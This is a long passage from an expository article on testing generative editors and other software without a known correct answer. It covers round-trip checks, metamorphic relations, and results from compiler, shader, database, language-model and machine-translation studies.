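# Checking generative edits without ground truth: round trips, composition identities and symmetry tests

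## Unfaithful edits and the problem of testing without a correct answer

A generative editor is a program that takes a picture, text or file and an instruction in ordinary words ("make the sofa blue", "convert the prices to dollars") and produces a new version. The edit is faithful if the new version contains the change the user asked for and otherwise matches the old one. An unfaithful edit changes something that should have stayed the same, or makes a different change from the one requested. Often this involves content substitution, in which the editor replaces something in the source with something equally plausible that nobody asked for. The substitution is silent if nothing in the output shows that it happened.

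Office scanners made silent substitutions for years before generative editors existed. In July 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel scanned a construction plan on a Xerox WorkCentre and printed the result. As he recounts in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the printed floor area was about 22 square metres for one room and 14 for the much larger room next to it. The wrong digits were clean and well set. In a cost table scanned some weeks earlier, a 65 had become an 85. The machine was putting patches of the image in the wrong places. It was not misreading characters and retyping them, because Kriesel had switched text recognition off.

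The errors came from the way the software compressed scans. It cut each page into small segments, grouped the segments that looked alike, stored one member of each group and reused it in place of the others. When the matching was too loose, the software could group a 6 with the 8s and reproduce it as a perfect 8. The file format, JBIG2, also allows an encoder to store the difference between each segment and its replacement, which would have repaired such errors, but Xerox's software seems to have omitted that step. In *Update on Scanning Issue*, Xerox vice president Rick Dastin first told customers that they would not see substitutions at the factory settings. Four days later he conceded that a software bug allowed them even at the highest quality setting. Xerox (2013) still held that the problem was unlikely outside "stress documents", meaning pages with small or hard-to-read type, stray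 pixels or a history of repeated scanning. Kriesel disagreed, reporting that characters that were small but perfectly readable on paper had changed too. He said the bug was eight years old and was present in machine families with hundreds of thousands of devices in use.

People noticed the errors because the scanned values looked implausible, before anyone compared scan and paper digit by digit. The plan looked odd because larger rooms should have larger areas, and the cost table looked odd because such tables usually list prices in ascending order. A more systematic test would have been to scan the same sheet twice and compare the files. Of the two machines Kriesel tried, this would have exposed the WorkCentre 7556, which produced new wrong numbers on each of three runs, but not the 7535, which made the same errors every time.

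Generative models carry the same risk as the Xerox system, which did not use one. *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions* (Hofer and Böhme, 2024) examines image compression schemes that use neural networks to reconstruct the picture. One of them, HiFiC, uses a generative network to synthesise fine detail from a compact code. It changed the number 2264-7668 in a photograph to 2254-7664, and the wrong digits were clear enough that a commercial text-recognition service read them too. An ordinary JPEG of the same file size smeared the number, so a viewer could at least see that it was unreliable. Hofer and Böhme inspected reconstructions of 552 images by eye and found that all five schemes they tried had changed the meaning of some images. For example, an 8 became a 6, a church tower lost its cross and a braking car lost its brake lights. The study was exploratory and does not give an error rate.

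A scan or a decompressed file should match the original, so anyone who still has the original can check it. An editor has to change something, so a difference between its input and output doesn't prove a fault, and usually no correct version exists to compare the output with.

### Testing without an oracle

A test oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct for a given input. Much of software testing practice assumes that one is available. Weyuker, in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), pointed out that in many situations testers cannot obtain one in practice, a difficulty now called the oracle problem. Chen, Cheung and Yiu, in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), give the example of a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. A tester can easily confirm that the path exists, but not that it is the shortest.

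Chen and colleagues proposed running the program again on a related input. If the connections work in both directions, the shortest path from *y* to *x* must be as long as the one from *x* to *y*, so a program that returns two different lengths has a bug, whatever the true length is. The standard example today is the sine function, which *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) works through for the input 12. Suppose a program returns −0.5365, which few people could check offhand. Since sin(π − *x*) = sin(*x*) for every *x*, the tester can compute sin(π − 12) with the same program and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program is faulty.

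A property of this kind is a metamorphic relation: it must hold between the outputs of two or more runs of a correct system, whatever the correct output is. In symbols, for a program *P*,

R_in(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ R_out(*P*(*x*₁), *P*(*x*₂)).

For the sine, R_in is the relation *x*₂ = π − *x*₁, and R_out is the equality of the two outputs. Identity checks on numerical programs are older than 1998, as Segura and colleagues note, but the report by Chen and colleagues extended the idea to inequalities, subsets and any other relation one can state. It also showed that a relation can expose a bug even when the program's original answer is correct. Their program for solving linear equations correctly returned (0, 0, ⅓) for a system of three equations, and substituting these values into the equations would have confirmed the answer. When they swapped two of the equations, which cannot affect the solution,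 the program reported that no solution existed.

The method is attractive largely because it saves human work. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, stresses that a tester writes a relation once and can then apply it to any number of inputs, whereas each labelled example takes human work. According to Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NOETHER*, the method entered the IEEE/ISO/IEC software-testing standards in 2022, and testers have applied it to compilers, search engines, language models and much else.

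### Five relations for an editor

Here E(*x*, *p*) denotes the output of an editor given the source *x* and the instruction *p*. The notation *a* ≈ *b* means that *a* and *b* have the same content, which in practice means that S(*a*, *b*) ≥ τ for some similarity function S and threshold τ. Five relations cover most of what testers require of an editor.

| Relation | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
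| Round-trip check | E(E(*x*, *p*), *p*⁻¹) ≈ *x* | Add a hat, then remove it |
| No-op test | E(*x*, "change nothing") ≈ *x* | Ask for an exact copy |
| Composition identity | E(E(*x*, *p*), *q*) ≈ E(*x*, *p* and *q*) | Hat first and scarf second, or both at once |
| Equivariance | E(T(*x*), *p*ᵀ) ≈ T(E(*x*, *p*)) | Mirror the photo and edit it, or edit it and mirror the result |
| Preservation | A(E(*x*, *p*)) ≈ A(*x*) for any attribute A that *p* does not mention | The hat leaves the eye colour alone |

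In the round-trip check, *p* is the forward edit and *p*⁻¹ is the backward edit, the instruction that should undo it. A good backward edit can be hard to write. *NoHumansRequired* (2025) describes an automatic pipeline that produces training examples for image editors, in which a language model rewrites each instruction into its inverse. For one deletion, the inverse had to list a small cactus on the windowsill, a half-eaten bowl of cereal, a remote control, a crocheted blanket and a dog toy, along with their positions. The pipeline could list these objects because it had kept the written description used to generate the picture. An ordinary photograph has no such description, so an editor told to "put the things back" has to invent them, and the round trip may fail even if the deletion was flawless.

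The same pipeline uses the backward edit as a filter. Suppose the instruction is to remove a cat from a sofa, but the picture never contained a cat. The editor does nothing and appears to have succeeded. The inverse instruction, "add the cat on the sofa", should lead back to the original picture. Because that picture has no cat, the backward example gets a low score, and the pipeline discards both the forward and backward examples.

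Under one composition identity, two edits that do not interfere with each other should give the same result in either order. Order can matter when edits do interfere. For example, painting a wall white and then blue leaves it blue, while the reverse order leaves it white. Under another identity, a single suitable instruction should turn one edited version of a photo into another edited version of the same photo. *NoHumansRequired* uses this identity to build additional examples.

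In the equivariance formula, T is a transformation such as a left-right flip, and *p*ᵀ is the instruction adjusted to match it. For example, when the photo is mirrored, "paint the left car red" must become "paint the right car red". If the tester doesn't adjust the instruction, the test will count a correct edit as an error.

The no-op test and preservation compare an output with its own input, so they need only one run and are not strictly metamorphic relations. They belong with the others because they also don't require a known correct output. A program can pass the no-op test by returning the file unchanged, so passing is little evidence of how it behaves when an edit is needed. Preservation requires measuring the attribute, often with another trained model that can itself be wrong.

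### A price list, there and back

For example, an editor might be given a list of four items priced in euros. The forward edit is "convert the prices to dollars at 1.25 dollars to the euro", and the backward edit is "convert the prices to euros at the same rate". The editor makes two mistakes in the forward edit.

| Item | Original (€) | Correct ($) | Editor's output ($) | After the backward edit (€) |
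|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk lamp | 40.00 | 50.00 | 50.00 | 40.00 |
| Office chair | 120.00 | 150.00 | 120.00 | 120.00 |
| Bookshelf | 85.00 | 106.25 | 160.25 | 128.20 |
| Filing cabinet | 64.00 | 80.00 | 80.00 | 64.00 |

On the bookshelf line, the editor swapped two digits. The backward edit converts the wrong figure correctly and returns €128.20 instead of €85.00, so the round trip reveals the error. On the chair line, the editor changed the currency sign but not the number. The backward edit does the same, which restores the original price and hides the error. The round trip therefore detects an error on only one line, although half of the dollar list is wrong.

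A preservation test would catch the error in the chair's price, because a currency conversion should not change the ratio between two prices. The chair costs three times as much as the lamp in euros but only 2.4 times as much in dollars. If the editor had instead used a rate of 1.20 throughout, in both directions, every dollar price would be wrong, but the ratios would be preserved and the round trip would return the original euro prices. To detect that error, somebody would have to check the rate itself, which amounts to having an oracle.

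A failed round trip is also ambiguous because it involves two edits. If the editor had written the correct $106.25 for the bookshelf and then misread it as 160.25 when converting back to euros, the final list would show the same €128.20. This would be a false alarm, because the check would fail even though the first edit was faithful.

### Necessary, not sufficient

Satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing reinforcement learning systems, states this as a one-way implication: if the inputs stand in the required relation and the outputs do not, the program is incorrect. If the outputs do, the program may still be incorrect. For example, a program that returns *x*(π − *x*) for the sine of *x* satisfies the sine relation for every input, but for 12 it returns about −106, which is outside the sine's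 range of −1 to 1.

How many errors these tests miss depends on the system and the relations. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, ran such tests on inputs that also had human labels, so they could count the wrong answers that passed. One task asked whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In 23% of the tests the relation held although the model's answer to the original input was wrong, and in about 6% the answer was wrong and the relation failed. The checks thus passed roughly four out of five wrong answers. Cho and colleagues suggest this is because a model that gets the original wrong tends to get the altered version wrong in a similar way, much as the WorkCentre 7535 did with its digits. The models were GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, all long superseded. Newer models would give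 other figures, but the tests would still miss errors that are consistent across both versions.

A failure proves a fault only if the relation must hold, and testers often have to guess whether it does. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) calls this the perennial weakness of the method, because people guess relations, mine them from data or crowdsource them, without proof that they are valid. With language, testers can also apply a valid relation badly. Cho and colleagues used the relation that a misspelling should not change the answer, but their software misspelt "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile, and it is hard to call a different answer to that question a fault. Cho and colleagues inspected more than 900 violations by hand and found that about 62% were real faults.

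The sine test compares two numbers, but every check on an editor also needs a similarity function and a threshold. Terragni notes that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle. For the price list, an exact comparison could raise a false alarm. If the instruction had asked for whole dollars, the bookshelf would correctly cost $106 and come back at €84.80. Rounding can shift a returned price by up to 40 cents, so the tester allows that much, but then a real error that turns €85.00 into €85.30 also passes. A score for the whole list is looser still. Seven of its eight entries (four names and four prices) survived the round trip, which gives a similarity of 0.875. With a threshold of 0.8, the list with the €128.20 bookshelf counts as unchanged.

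Cho and colleagues scored free-form answers on a different scale, which measures closeness of meaning. They used a threshold of 0.8 for answers that should agree and 0.4 for answers that should differ. They picked both values by looking through preliminary results and keeping 75% of the real faults, giving up the other quarter to reduce false alarms.

The choice is harder for pictures, because a score for the whole image gives little weight to a small detail. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports a composite score calibrated on known distortions. Identical images score 1.0, images with light blur or JPEG compression score between 0.87 and 0.97, greyscale conversions score between 0.60 and 0.80, and random noise scores below 0.10. Hofer and Böhme found the altered telephone-style number in a crop that covers 0.41% of its photograph. A copy that differed only in those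 two digits would probably score higher on such a scale than a faithful copy with a slight blur.

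## Compilers, databases and language models as programs under test

Metamorphic testing has its strongest record on programs with exact output, where similarity scores matter less. Compilers are the best-known case. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run, so like an editor it rewrites a text and has to preserve part of it, in this case the meaning. If the compiler changes the meaning without crashing, an error called a miscompilation, the translated program runs but behaves incorrectly. Programmers then tend to look for the error in their own code, because they trust the compiler.

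### Deleting code that never ran

Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, found a cheap way to make pairs of programs that must behave identically. Their tool, Orion, works in four steps:

1. It compiles a test program with optimisation switched off, runs it on a fixed set of inputs, and records the output and the lines that ran.
2. It deletes some of the statements that did not run, choosing them at random.
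3. It recompiles the shortened program at each of the compiler's optimisation levels and runs it on the same inputs.
4. It compares the output with the record. If they differ, the compiler has a bug.

If *P* is the original program, *Q* the shortened one and *I* the set of inputs, then *Q*(*i*) = *P*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*. Le and colleagues call two such programs equivalent modulo inputs. The programs may behave differently on other inputs, but the test never uses those. The compiler has to produce code that is correct for every input, so deleting a statement can change which optimisations the compiler applies, even to the code that does run.

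A bug in Clang, a widely used C compiler, shows how this happens. Orion started from a short program in the test suite of another compiler, GCC. The program passes some small records to a function that makes ten checks, each of which aborts the program if a value is wrong. All the values were right, so none of the ten abort commands ran, and Orion deleted five of them. This made the function short enough for Clang to inline it, which means copying it into the place that calls it. Two later optimisations then clashed. One combined a record's three one-byte fields into a single four-byte read. The other treated that read as invalid, because it went past the end of the record, and left out the instructions that fill in the values. Every compiler that Le and colleagues tried had compiled the original program correctly.

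In eleven months they filed 195 reports on GCC and LLVM, which includes Clang. Developers confirmed 147 of them as separate bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 produced wrong code, 33 crashed the compiler and 19 made it hang or run very slowly. Nearly all came from shortened versions of random programs generated by another tool, Csmith, and none of the programs had exposed a bug before Orion shortened it. Csmith on its own had found about 40 wrong-code bugs in GCC over several years, and Orion found about as many in less than one year. Although random programs look nothing like ordinary software, at least some of the bugs they expose matter in practice. Other people later ran into one of them when GCC miscompiled the film player mplayer.

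The relation is exact as long as the program is deterministic, because deleting code that never ran cannot alter the output. The deletion also cannot introduce undefined behaviour, the C standard's term for operations, such as signed integer overflow, after which the compiler may do anything. The tool that records which lines ran sometimes marked a loop as unexecuted although a statement inside it had run, so Le and colleagues made Orion check nested statements before deleting anything.

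Sun, Le and Su later extended the method to alter code that runs as well, in *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*. Luo, Xia and colleagues (2026) applied it to quantum computing software in *QEMI*.

The bug count doesn't show how many bugs Orion missed. Le and colleagues put the number of shortened programs between millions and tens of millions, so any single passed comparison is very weak evidence that the compiler is sound.

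### Shaders that must draw the same picture

A shader is a small program that computes the colour of each pixel on a graphics processor. The graphics driver compiles it on the user's device, so a game's developer cannot check the result in advance. There is often no single correct image, because the shading language leaves details such as rounding to the manufacturer. *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers* (Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues, 2017) therefore compares images produced by the same driver. Its tool, GLFuzz, which grew into the GraphicsFuzz project, turns a shader into a longer one that should draw the same image.

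GLFuzz can rewrite a shader in six ways. For example, it can insert code that never runs, put existing code inside a loop that runs exactly once, or replace an expression *e* with *e* × 1. An optimising compiler would normally remove these additions, so GLFuzz makes them depend on two numbers that the shader receives only when it runs. The numbers are always 0 and 1, so code that runs only if the first is greater than the second never runs, but the compiler has to translate it as if it might.

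Donaldson and colleagues compared colour histograms rather than individual pixels, because even harmless rewriting can lead the compiler to reorder arithmetic and so change the rounding. A histogram counts how many pixels fall into each range of colours, and the chi-squared distance between two histograms adds up the squared differences between the counts, each divided by the count in the first image. They flagged a pair of images if the distance was above 100, a threshold they chose in early trials. This measure ignores position, so if a faulty driver drew the whole picture upside down, the two histograms would be identical and the pair would pass.

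Donaldson and colleagues took 100 shaders from a public website and tested 100 rewritten versions of each for each of three platforms (desktop, web and Android), 30,000 in all. They ran them on 17 combinations of graphics processor and driver, covering all seven major designers. When the images from an original and its rewritten version differed, GLFuzz could undo the rewriting bit by bit until only the changes that caused the difference were left. Three colleagues then looked at 975 of these reduced pairs for a few seconds each. For 407 pairs, or 42%, at least two of the three saw no difference. Nobody looked at the pairs below the histogram threshold, so the number of visible differences the histogram missed is unknown. The 975 also exclude one of the six kinds of rewriting, because a bug in GLFuzz sometimes made it change what the shader computed.

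After closer inspection, the team logged 71 issues. Seven were false alarms, mainly because some shaders are so sensitive to rounding that a harmless change alters the picture. The other 64 were 33 wrong images, 20 compilation errors, one endless loop, six device crashes or freezes, and four possible leaks of private data. In the worst leak, a malicious web page on a Samsung Galaxy S6 could capture the contents of other browser tabs. All seven designers confirmed and fixed at least one bug. In *Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production*, Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson describe how they later used the method to add tests to the official conformance suite for Vulkan, a graphics standard.

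On a Chromebook with an ARM graphics processor, the original shader drew a flat image and the rewritten one drew a three-dimensional scene. Other devices drew the three-dimensional scene from the original shader. The driver had apparently miscompiled the original, and the padding in the rewritten shader happened to block the faulty optimisation. A mismatch shows that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. Here, a tester who assumed the original was right would have blamed the correct image.

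### Three queries that must add up to a table

Database testers have a composition identity that needs no similarity score at all. In SQL, the standard language for querying databases, a condition on a row can be true, false or unknown. It is unknown when the value it depends on is missing, which SQL marks as NULL. Every row falls into exactly one of the three groups, so three queries that each fetch one group must together return the whole table. Manuel Rigger and Zhendong Su introduced this test, called ternary logic partitioning, in *Finding Bugs in Database Systems via Query Partitioning* (2020). The database writer Justin Jaffray gives the identity as

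*Q*_t + *Q*_f + *Q*_N = *Q*,

where *Q* is the unfiltered query, the other three fetch the rows for which the condition is true, false and unknown, and the plus sign means pooling the rows.

Suppose a shop keeps ten products in a table, two of them without a price, and the tester picks the condition "price > 100".

| Row | Product | Price | price > 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desk lamp | 40 | false |
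| 2 | Office chair | 120 | true |
| 3 | Bookshelf | 85 | false |
| 4 | Filing cabinet | 64 | false |
| 5 | Standing desk | 310 | true |
| 6 | Footrest | NULL | unknown |
| 7 | Coat rack | 100 | false |
| 8 | Sofa | 540 | true |
| 9 | Wall clock | NULL | unknown |
| 10 | Whiteboard | 150 | true |

The queries should return four, four and two rows, which add up to ten. If a faulty database treats "not more than 100" as "less than 100", the coat rack drops out of the second result, the parts add up to nine and the test fails. If the database instead treats "more than 100" as "at least 100" in every query, the coat rack moves from the second result to the first. The total is still ten, so the test passes, although two of the three answers are wrong. A tester who forgot about missing prices and ran only the first two queries would get eight rows from a correct database and raise a false alarm.

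Rigger (2022) illustrates the method with a bug in MySQL. One table held the value 0.0 and the other held −0.0. The two are equal, so a query for matching values should have returned the pair. MySQL returned it for the unfiltered query but for none of the three filtered ones. The method also works for summaries. For example, the highest price in the ten-row table must equal the highest of the maxima from the three queries.

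The paper's abstract, quoted on the research-summary site It Will Never Work in Theory (2021), reports 175 bugs in systems including MySQL, TiDB, SQLite and CockroachDB, of which developers had fixed 125. Only 77 were logic bugs, meaning that the database returned a wrong result without reporting an error. The others were errors and crashes, which a tester can spot without checking any relation. Another way to find logic bugs is to compare one database's results with another's, but the makers of CockroachDB found that they could not use PostgreSQL as an oracle because the two systems interpret some queries slightly differently.

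*Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-optimizing Reference Engine Construction* (Rigger and Su, 2020) describes a second relation, which compares an ordinary query with a version rewritten so that the database cannot optimise it. In one SQLite example, a table contained only the value −1, but a search for values starting with a minus sign returned nothing. Testing with this relation uncovered 159 bugs, 141 of which were fixed. By 2022 Rigger had found more than 450 bugs with SQLancer, his database-testing tool.

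### How close a few relations come to an oracle

Bug counts show that relations find faults, but not what share of all faults they find. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, measured this share on five small Java programs, using thousands of copies with one planted fault each. Students with no experience of metamorphic testing wrote the relations. After three hours of training, each student worked alone for up to 90 minutes per program. For the matrix program, a relation might be that doubling every entry of one matrix doubles every entry of the product. Together, the students wrote 99 valid relations and 11 invalid ones. The trainers usually recognised an invalid relation in under a minute.

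Liu and colleagues compared the relations with two benchmarks, each using 1,000 random inputs. The lower one counted only the faulty copies that crashed. The upper one compared every output with that of the correct program, so it had a true oracle. They scored a set of relations by how much of the gap between the two it closed:

*M* = (*n*_relations − *n*_crash) / (*n*_oracle − *n*_crash),

where each *n* is the number of faulty copies that a method detected. A score of 0 means that the relations added nothing to watching for crashes, and 1 means that they did as well as the oracle.

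| Program | Lines of code | Faulty copies | Relations | *M* with all relations | Average number needed for *M* ≥ 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 153 | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Automaton minimisation | 929 | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Multiple knapsack | 808 | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
| Sparse matrix multiplication | 259 | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Set cover | 211 | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

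Scores can exceed 1 because the relations generate some inputs that the oracle benchmark didn't use. Single relations varied much more, with 19 of the 99 scoring at least 0.9 and 14 scoring below 0.1. The relations also exposed three real faults in the published code of two programs before anyone had planted artificial ones.

The variety of the relations mattered as well as their number. Four experienced assessors grouped relations that seemed similar to them, and Liu and colleagues drew relations from different groups. Across all the programs and assessors, these sets found significantly more faults than random sets of the same size, and their results varied less. Two relations that depend on the same property of a program tend to miss the same faults.

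Liu and colleagues use an analogy with polynomials to explain why so few relations suffice. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* can agree on at most *d* inputs. If a program computes the wrong one, a few random inputs will almost certainly reveal the error to someone who knows the right values. The analogy is loose, because a relation does not supply the right values. For instance, the relation sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) also holds on every input if the program computes *x*(π − *x*) instead of sine. More inputs would not help a tester who had only that relation, but a different kind of relation might.

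The programs were also small, with precise specifications that the students could understand quickly. Liu and colleagues expect that larger systems with several functions may need more relations.

### Half a million tests on language models

Cho and colleagues carried out the corresponding study for language models. They searched 1,024 papers, found 44 that stated usable relations, and compiled a catalogue of 191 relations covering 24 language tasks. Most require the output to stay the same after a change that should not matter, such as a paraphrase, a typing error or an irrelevant extra sentence. Others require it to change, for instance after the tester adds a negation. They implemented 36 of these relations for four tasks: answering questions about a text, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and identifying how two things mentioned in a text are related.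 They ran 561,267 tests on three models.

On average, a relation failed in 18% of tests. The failure rate varied less between models (14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama 3.1 and 21% for Hermes 2) than between relations, where it ranged from almost 0 to 80%. The relation with the 80% rate swaps two things and expects the opposite answer. For example, if the answer for two people is "parent", the answer after swapping them should be "child". Some of these failures are probably scoring errors, because the task often has several correct answers and the software could count a valid one as a mismatch.

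Across all four tasks, the original answer was right and the relation held in about 53% of tests. In 27% the answer was wrong but the relation held, and in 10% the answer was wrong and the relation failed, so the tests flagged roughly a quarter of the wrong answers. In the remaining 11% the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the model answered the altered input incorrectly. A labelled test of the original input would have missed those errors.

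Only 62% of the inspected failures were real faults, and the rest were false alarms. The most common cause of false alarms was that the software had changed the input too much or too little. Many others came from errors in comparing outputs. The comparison sometimes counted two replies as different when both meant "unknown". It also treated "son" and "successor" as conflicting descriptions of how Charles II was related to Charles I, though both are true.

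Rerunning a test does not reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho and colleagues repeated all 99,099 failed tests nine more times, and only 28% failed all ten times. The share was 21% for real faults and 46% for false alarms caused by a badly altered input, so a tester who kept only the failures that recurred every time would have discarded most of the real faults and kept nearly half of those false alarms.

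No larger study seems to have followed. In March 2026 Terragni, whose group ran this one, still described it as the most exhaustive to date. Research has also spread to other subjects. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a systematic survey, cites work on social bias, harmful code, and invented facts in systems that answer from retrieved documents.

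### Exact and approximate relations

Testing a compiler differs from testing a language model partly in how precise the relations are. Cho and colleagues contrast the rule that *x*² = (−*x*)² with an instruction such as "replace keywords with unrelated terms". The rule specifies exactly what to do and what must follow. The instruction is closer to a guideline, because two testers could reasonably disagree about which words are keywords and which terms are unrelated.

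Ordinary software can have the same problem when a relation is almost true. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test, written by a language model, which assumed that adding spaces to the end of a file would not change what a parser reads from it. This usually holds, but in some files the last block of text includes its trailing spaces, so a correct parser returns a different result and the test raises a false alarm. The researchers gave ChatGPT examples of these false alarms and asked it to fix the test, but the fix mostly covered similar cases, and other false alarms remained. With a file format, someone can at least look up the rule and list the exceptions, but no specification lists every rewording that preserves a sentence's meaning, or every change of shadow that should accompany a new hat in a photograph.

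How outputs are compared also matters. Donaldson and colleagues' relations were nearly exact, but they compared pictures with a similarity threshold, and 42% of the pairs they flagged had no visible difference. This is close to the 38% false alarms that Cho and colleagues found in text. Donaldson and colleagues could deal with this because GLFuzz cut each mismatch down to a few lines of code that an engineer could examine. With a language model, as Terragni points out, the cause may lie in billions of trained parameters, and there may be no particular line to correct.

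Randomness is another obstacle. Orion needs a deterministic program, because otherwise two runs could differ even when the compiler is correct. A generative editor may give different but equally faithful results for the same request, so a tester has to allow for that variation before treating a difference as an error.

The studies also count success differently. Liu and colleagues counted a faulty program as detected if any relation failed on any of about 1,000 inputs. Cho and colleagues checked whether one relation caught one wrong answer, which is much harder. Someone improving an editor can use the first approach, running many edits and studying the failures, even if most individual errors go undetected. Someone who has just edited a contract needs to know whether that contract is intact, so the detection rate of about a quarter is more relevant to them, though it comes from older models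 and questions with short answers.

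## Translation and code: round-trip scores compared with known answers

Cho and colleagues could count the errors their tests missed because the inputs came with correct answers. The same is possible in translation and programming, since many texts already have a human translation and many programs come with tests that a correct version must pass. Several groups have therefore scored the same systems both by round trip and against the known answers to see whether the two scores agree.

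### Five free translators in 2005

People who cannot read the target language have long checked translation software by translating a sentence into that language and back. Specialists distrusted this check, but according to Somers (2005), *Round-Trip Translation*, nobody had published figures showing that it was misleading. He took four texts of about 100 sentences each: two sets of French web pages, from the tourist offices of Marseille and the ski resort of Barèges, and two passages from the proceedings of the European Parliament, one in French and one in English. Five free online systems translated the French texts into English and the English text into German, then translated their own output back. This gave 20 pairs of scores, each with a forward score comparing the translation with a human one and a round-trip score comparing the back-translated text with the original.

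Somers scored the translations with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that a text shares with a reference, and the F-score, which also rewards matching words. He then calculated the correlation between forward and round-trip scores, which is 1 if they rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relation and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises. The correlation was −0.04 with BLEU and 0.61 with the F-score, which he thought far too low to be useful. For two of the four texts, the system with the best forward translation came fourth or fifth on the round trip.

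He also tested whether round-trip scores could be used to tell easy texts from hard ones. The easy texts were the story of Goldilocks, some Canadian weather forecasts and a tourist's phrase book, and the hard ones came from the first experiment. Forward BLEU scores were clearly higher for the easy texts, but the round-trip scores were about the same for all six. The correlations were −0.31 and 0.59.

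Round-trip scores were often higher than forward scores, especially when the forward translation was poor. Somers explains that a system that couldn't analyse a sentence fell back on translating word by word, which is easy to reverse. One system turned "tit for tat" into "melharuco para o tat", which is meaningless in Portuguese, and then back into "tit for tat". There were also false alarms, such as "Select this link to look at our home page", which became acceptable Italian but came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

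Somers thought that human judges might have given a different result, because a sentence can score well on both measures by containing the right words, even if it makes no sense. One sentence came back as a jumble beginning "Everyone of which here delighted become us", but it scored 0.59 on BLEU because it contained about two thirds of the original words.

### Words that went through unchanged

*Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Zhuo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) traced most of the earlier failures to copying. Statistical translation systems, which were widely used before neural networks, work from a table of known phrases and usually copy any word the table lacks. If the table lacks the English words "reclassified" and "Biotech", the system leaves them in the German sentence. This lowers the forward score because the German is wrong, but it raises the round-trip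 score because the copied words are still intact when the sentence is translated back into English.

To test this, Zhuo and colleagues trained several versions of Moses, a statistical translation system, for each of six language directions. They ran every version twice, once copying unknown words and once dropping them. The correlation between forward and round-trip BLEU was between −0.90 and −1.00 when the system copied unknown words, and between 0.99 and 1.00 when it dropped them.

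The correlations without copying overstate the agreement. Kendall's τ, which compares only the order of the systems, ranged from 0.20 to 1.00 without copying. For German to English, the ordinary correlation was 1.00 but τ was 0.20, probably because one or two very weak versions determined the fitted line while the others fell in nearly random order. Copying can clearly reverse the correlation, but six small groups of systems aren't enough to establish how close the agreement is without copying. Zhuo and colleagues also didn't rerun the systems from 2005.

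Neural systems copy about half as many words as statistical systems do. In German-to-English translation, the neural system left 9% of the words in an average sentence unchanged, compared with 17% for the statistical system, and most of that 9% were names that ought to stay the same.

### The score follows the last leg

A tester can judge a translator from language A to language B with either of two round trips, A→B→A or B→A→B. Both include the step from A to B, but only the second ends with it. Zhuo and colleagues compared these routes on 380 language pairs with two multilingual neural models, mBART50 and M2M-100. The table gives the correlation of each round-trip score with the forward score from A to B.

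| Measure | mBART50, A→B→A | mBART50, B→A→B | M2M-100, A→B→A | M2M-100, B→A→B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (words) | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| spBLEU (pieces of words) | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| chrF (characters) | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| BERTScore (meaning) | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.90 |

On every measure, the round-trip score reflects errors in the last leg more than errors in the first. Part of this difference may be an artefact. On the route B→A→B, the round-trip score and the last leg's own score both compare texts in language B, so a measure that gives low scores for that language lowers both.

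Comparing systems on the same language pair removes this problem. Zhuo and colleagues compared five systems on news texts in ten language directions. They used a formula to predict the forward score from the round-trip score. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.58 on average when the round trip began in A and 0.86 when it began in B. From English to Chinese, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.80.

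The round-trip score depends more on the backward edit, which the user discards, than on the forward edit, whose result the user keeps. A translator can avoid this problem by starting from a text in the target language, so that the translation being checked comes last. This rarely works for edits, because putting "add a hat" last means removing a hat first, and the editor would then have to guess which hat to put back.

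The round-trip score is also a much weaker predictor of translation quality for single sentences than for whole systems. When Zhuo and colleagues used round-trip scores to predict human ratings of individual translations, the correlation was 0.22 from Chinese to English and 0.44 from English to German. COMET-QE, a program trained to estimate quality without a reference translation, reached 0.47 and 0.64 on the same sentences. Adding the round-trip scores to it raised the correlations only to 0.48 and 0.67.

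The choice of similarity function also matters here. For English to German, BLEU alone gave a correlation of 0.20 and BERTScore gave 0.44. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, had already scored returned texts by meaning, and their scores correlated better with human judgements than those of any entry in the previous year's quality-estimation contest. Their method also worked consistently on statistical systems, so the doubt raised in 2005 about word matching seems to have been justified.

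### Round trips with current language models

Round trips have come back into use because language models now translate into languages for which few people can supply references or judge the output. The benchmark *M-GATE* (2026), for example, has a model translate 100 English sentences into each of 29 other languages. The model then translates them back in a separate request, so that it cannot see the originals. The judge only has to compare two English sentences. According to the benchmark's documentation, the score mixes the quality of the forward and backward translations.

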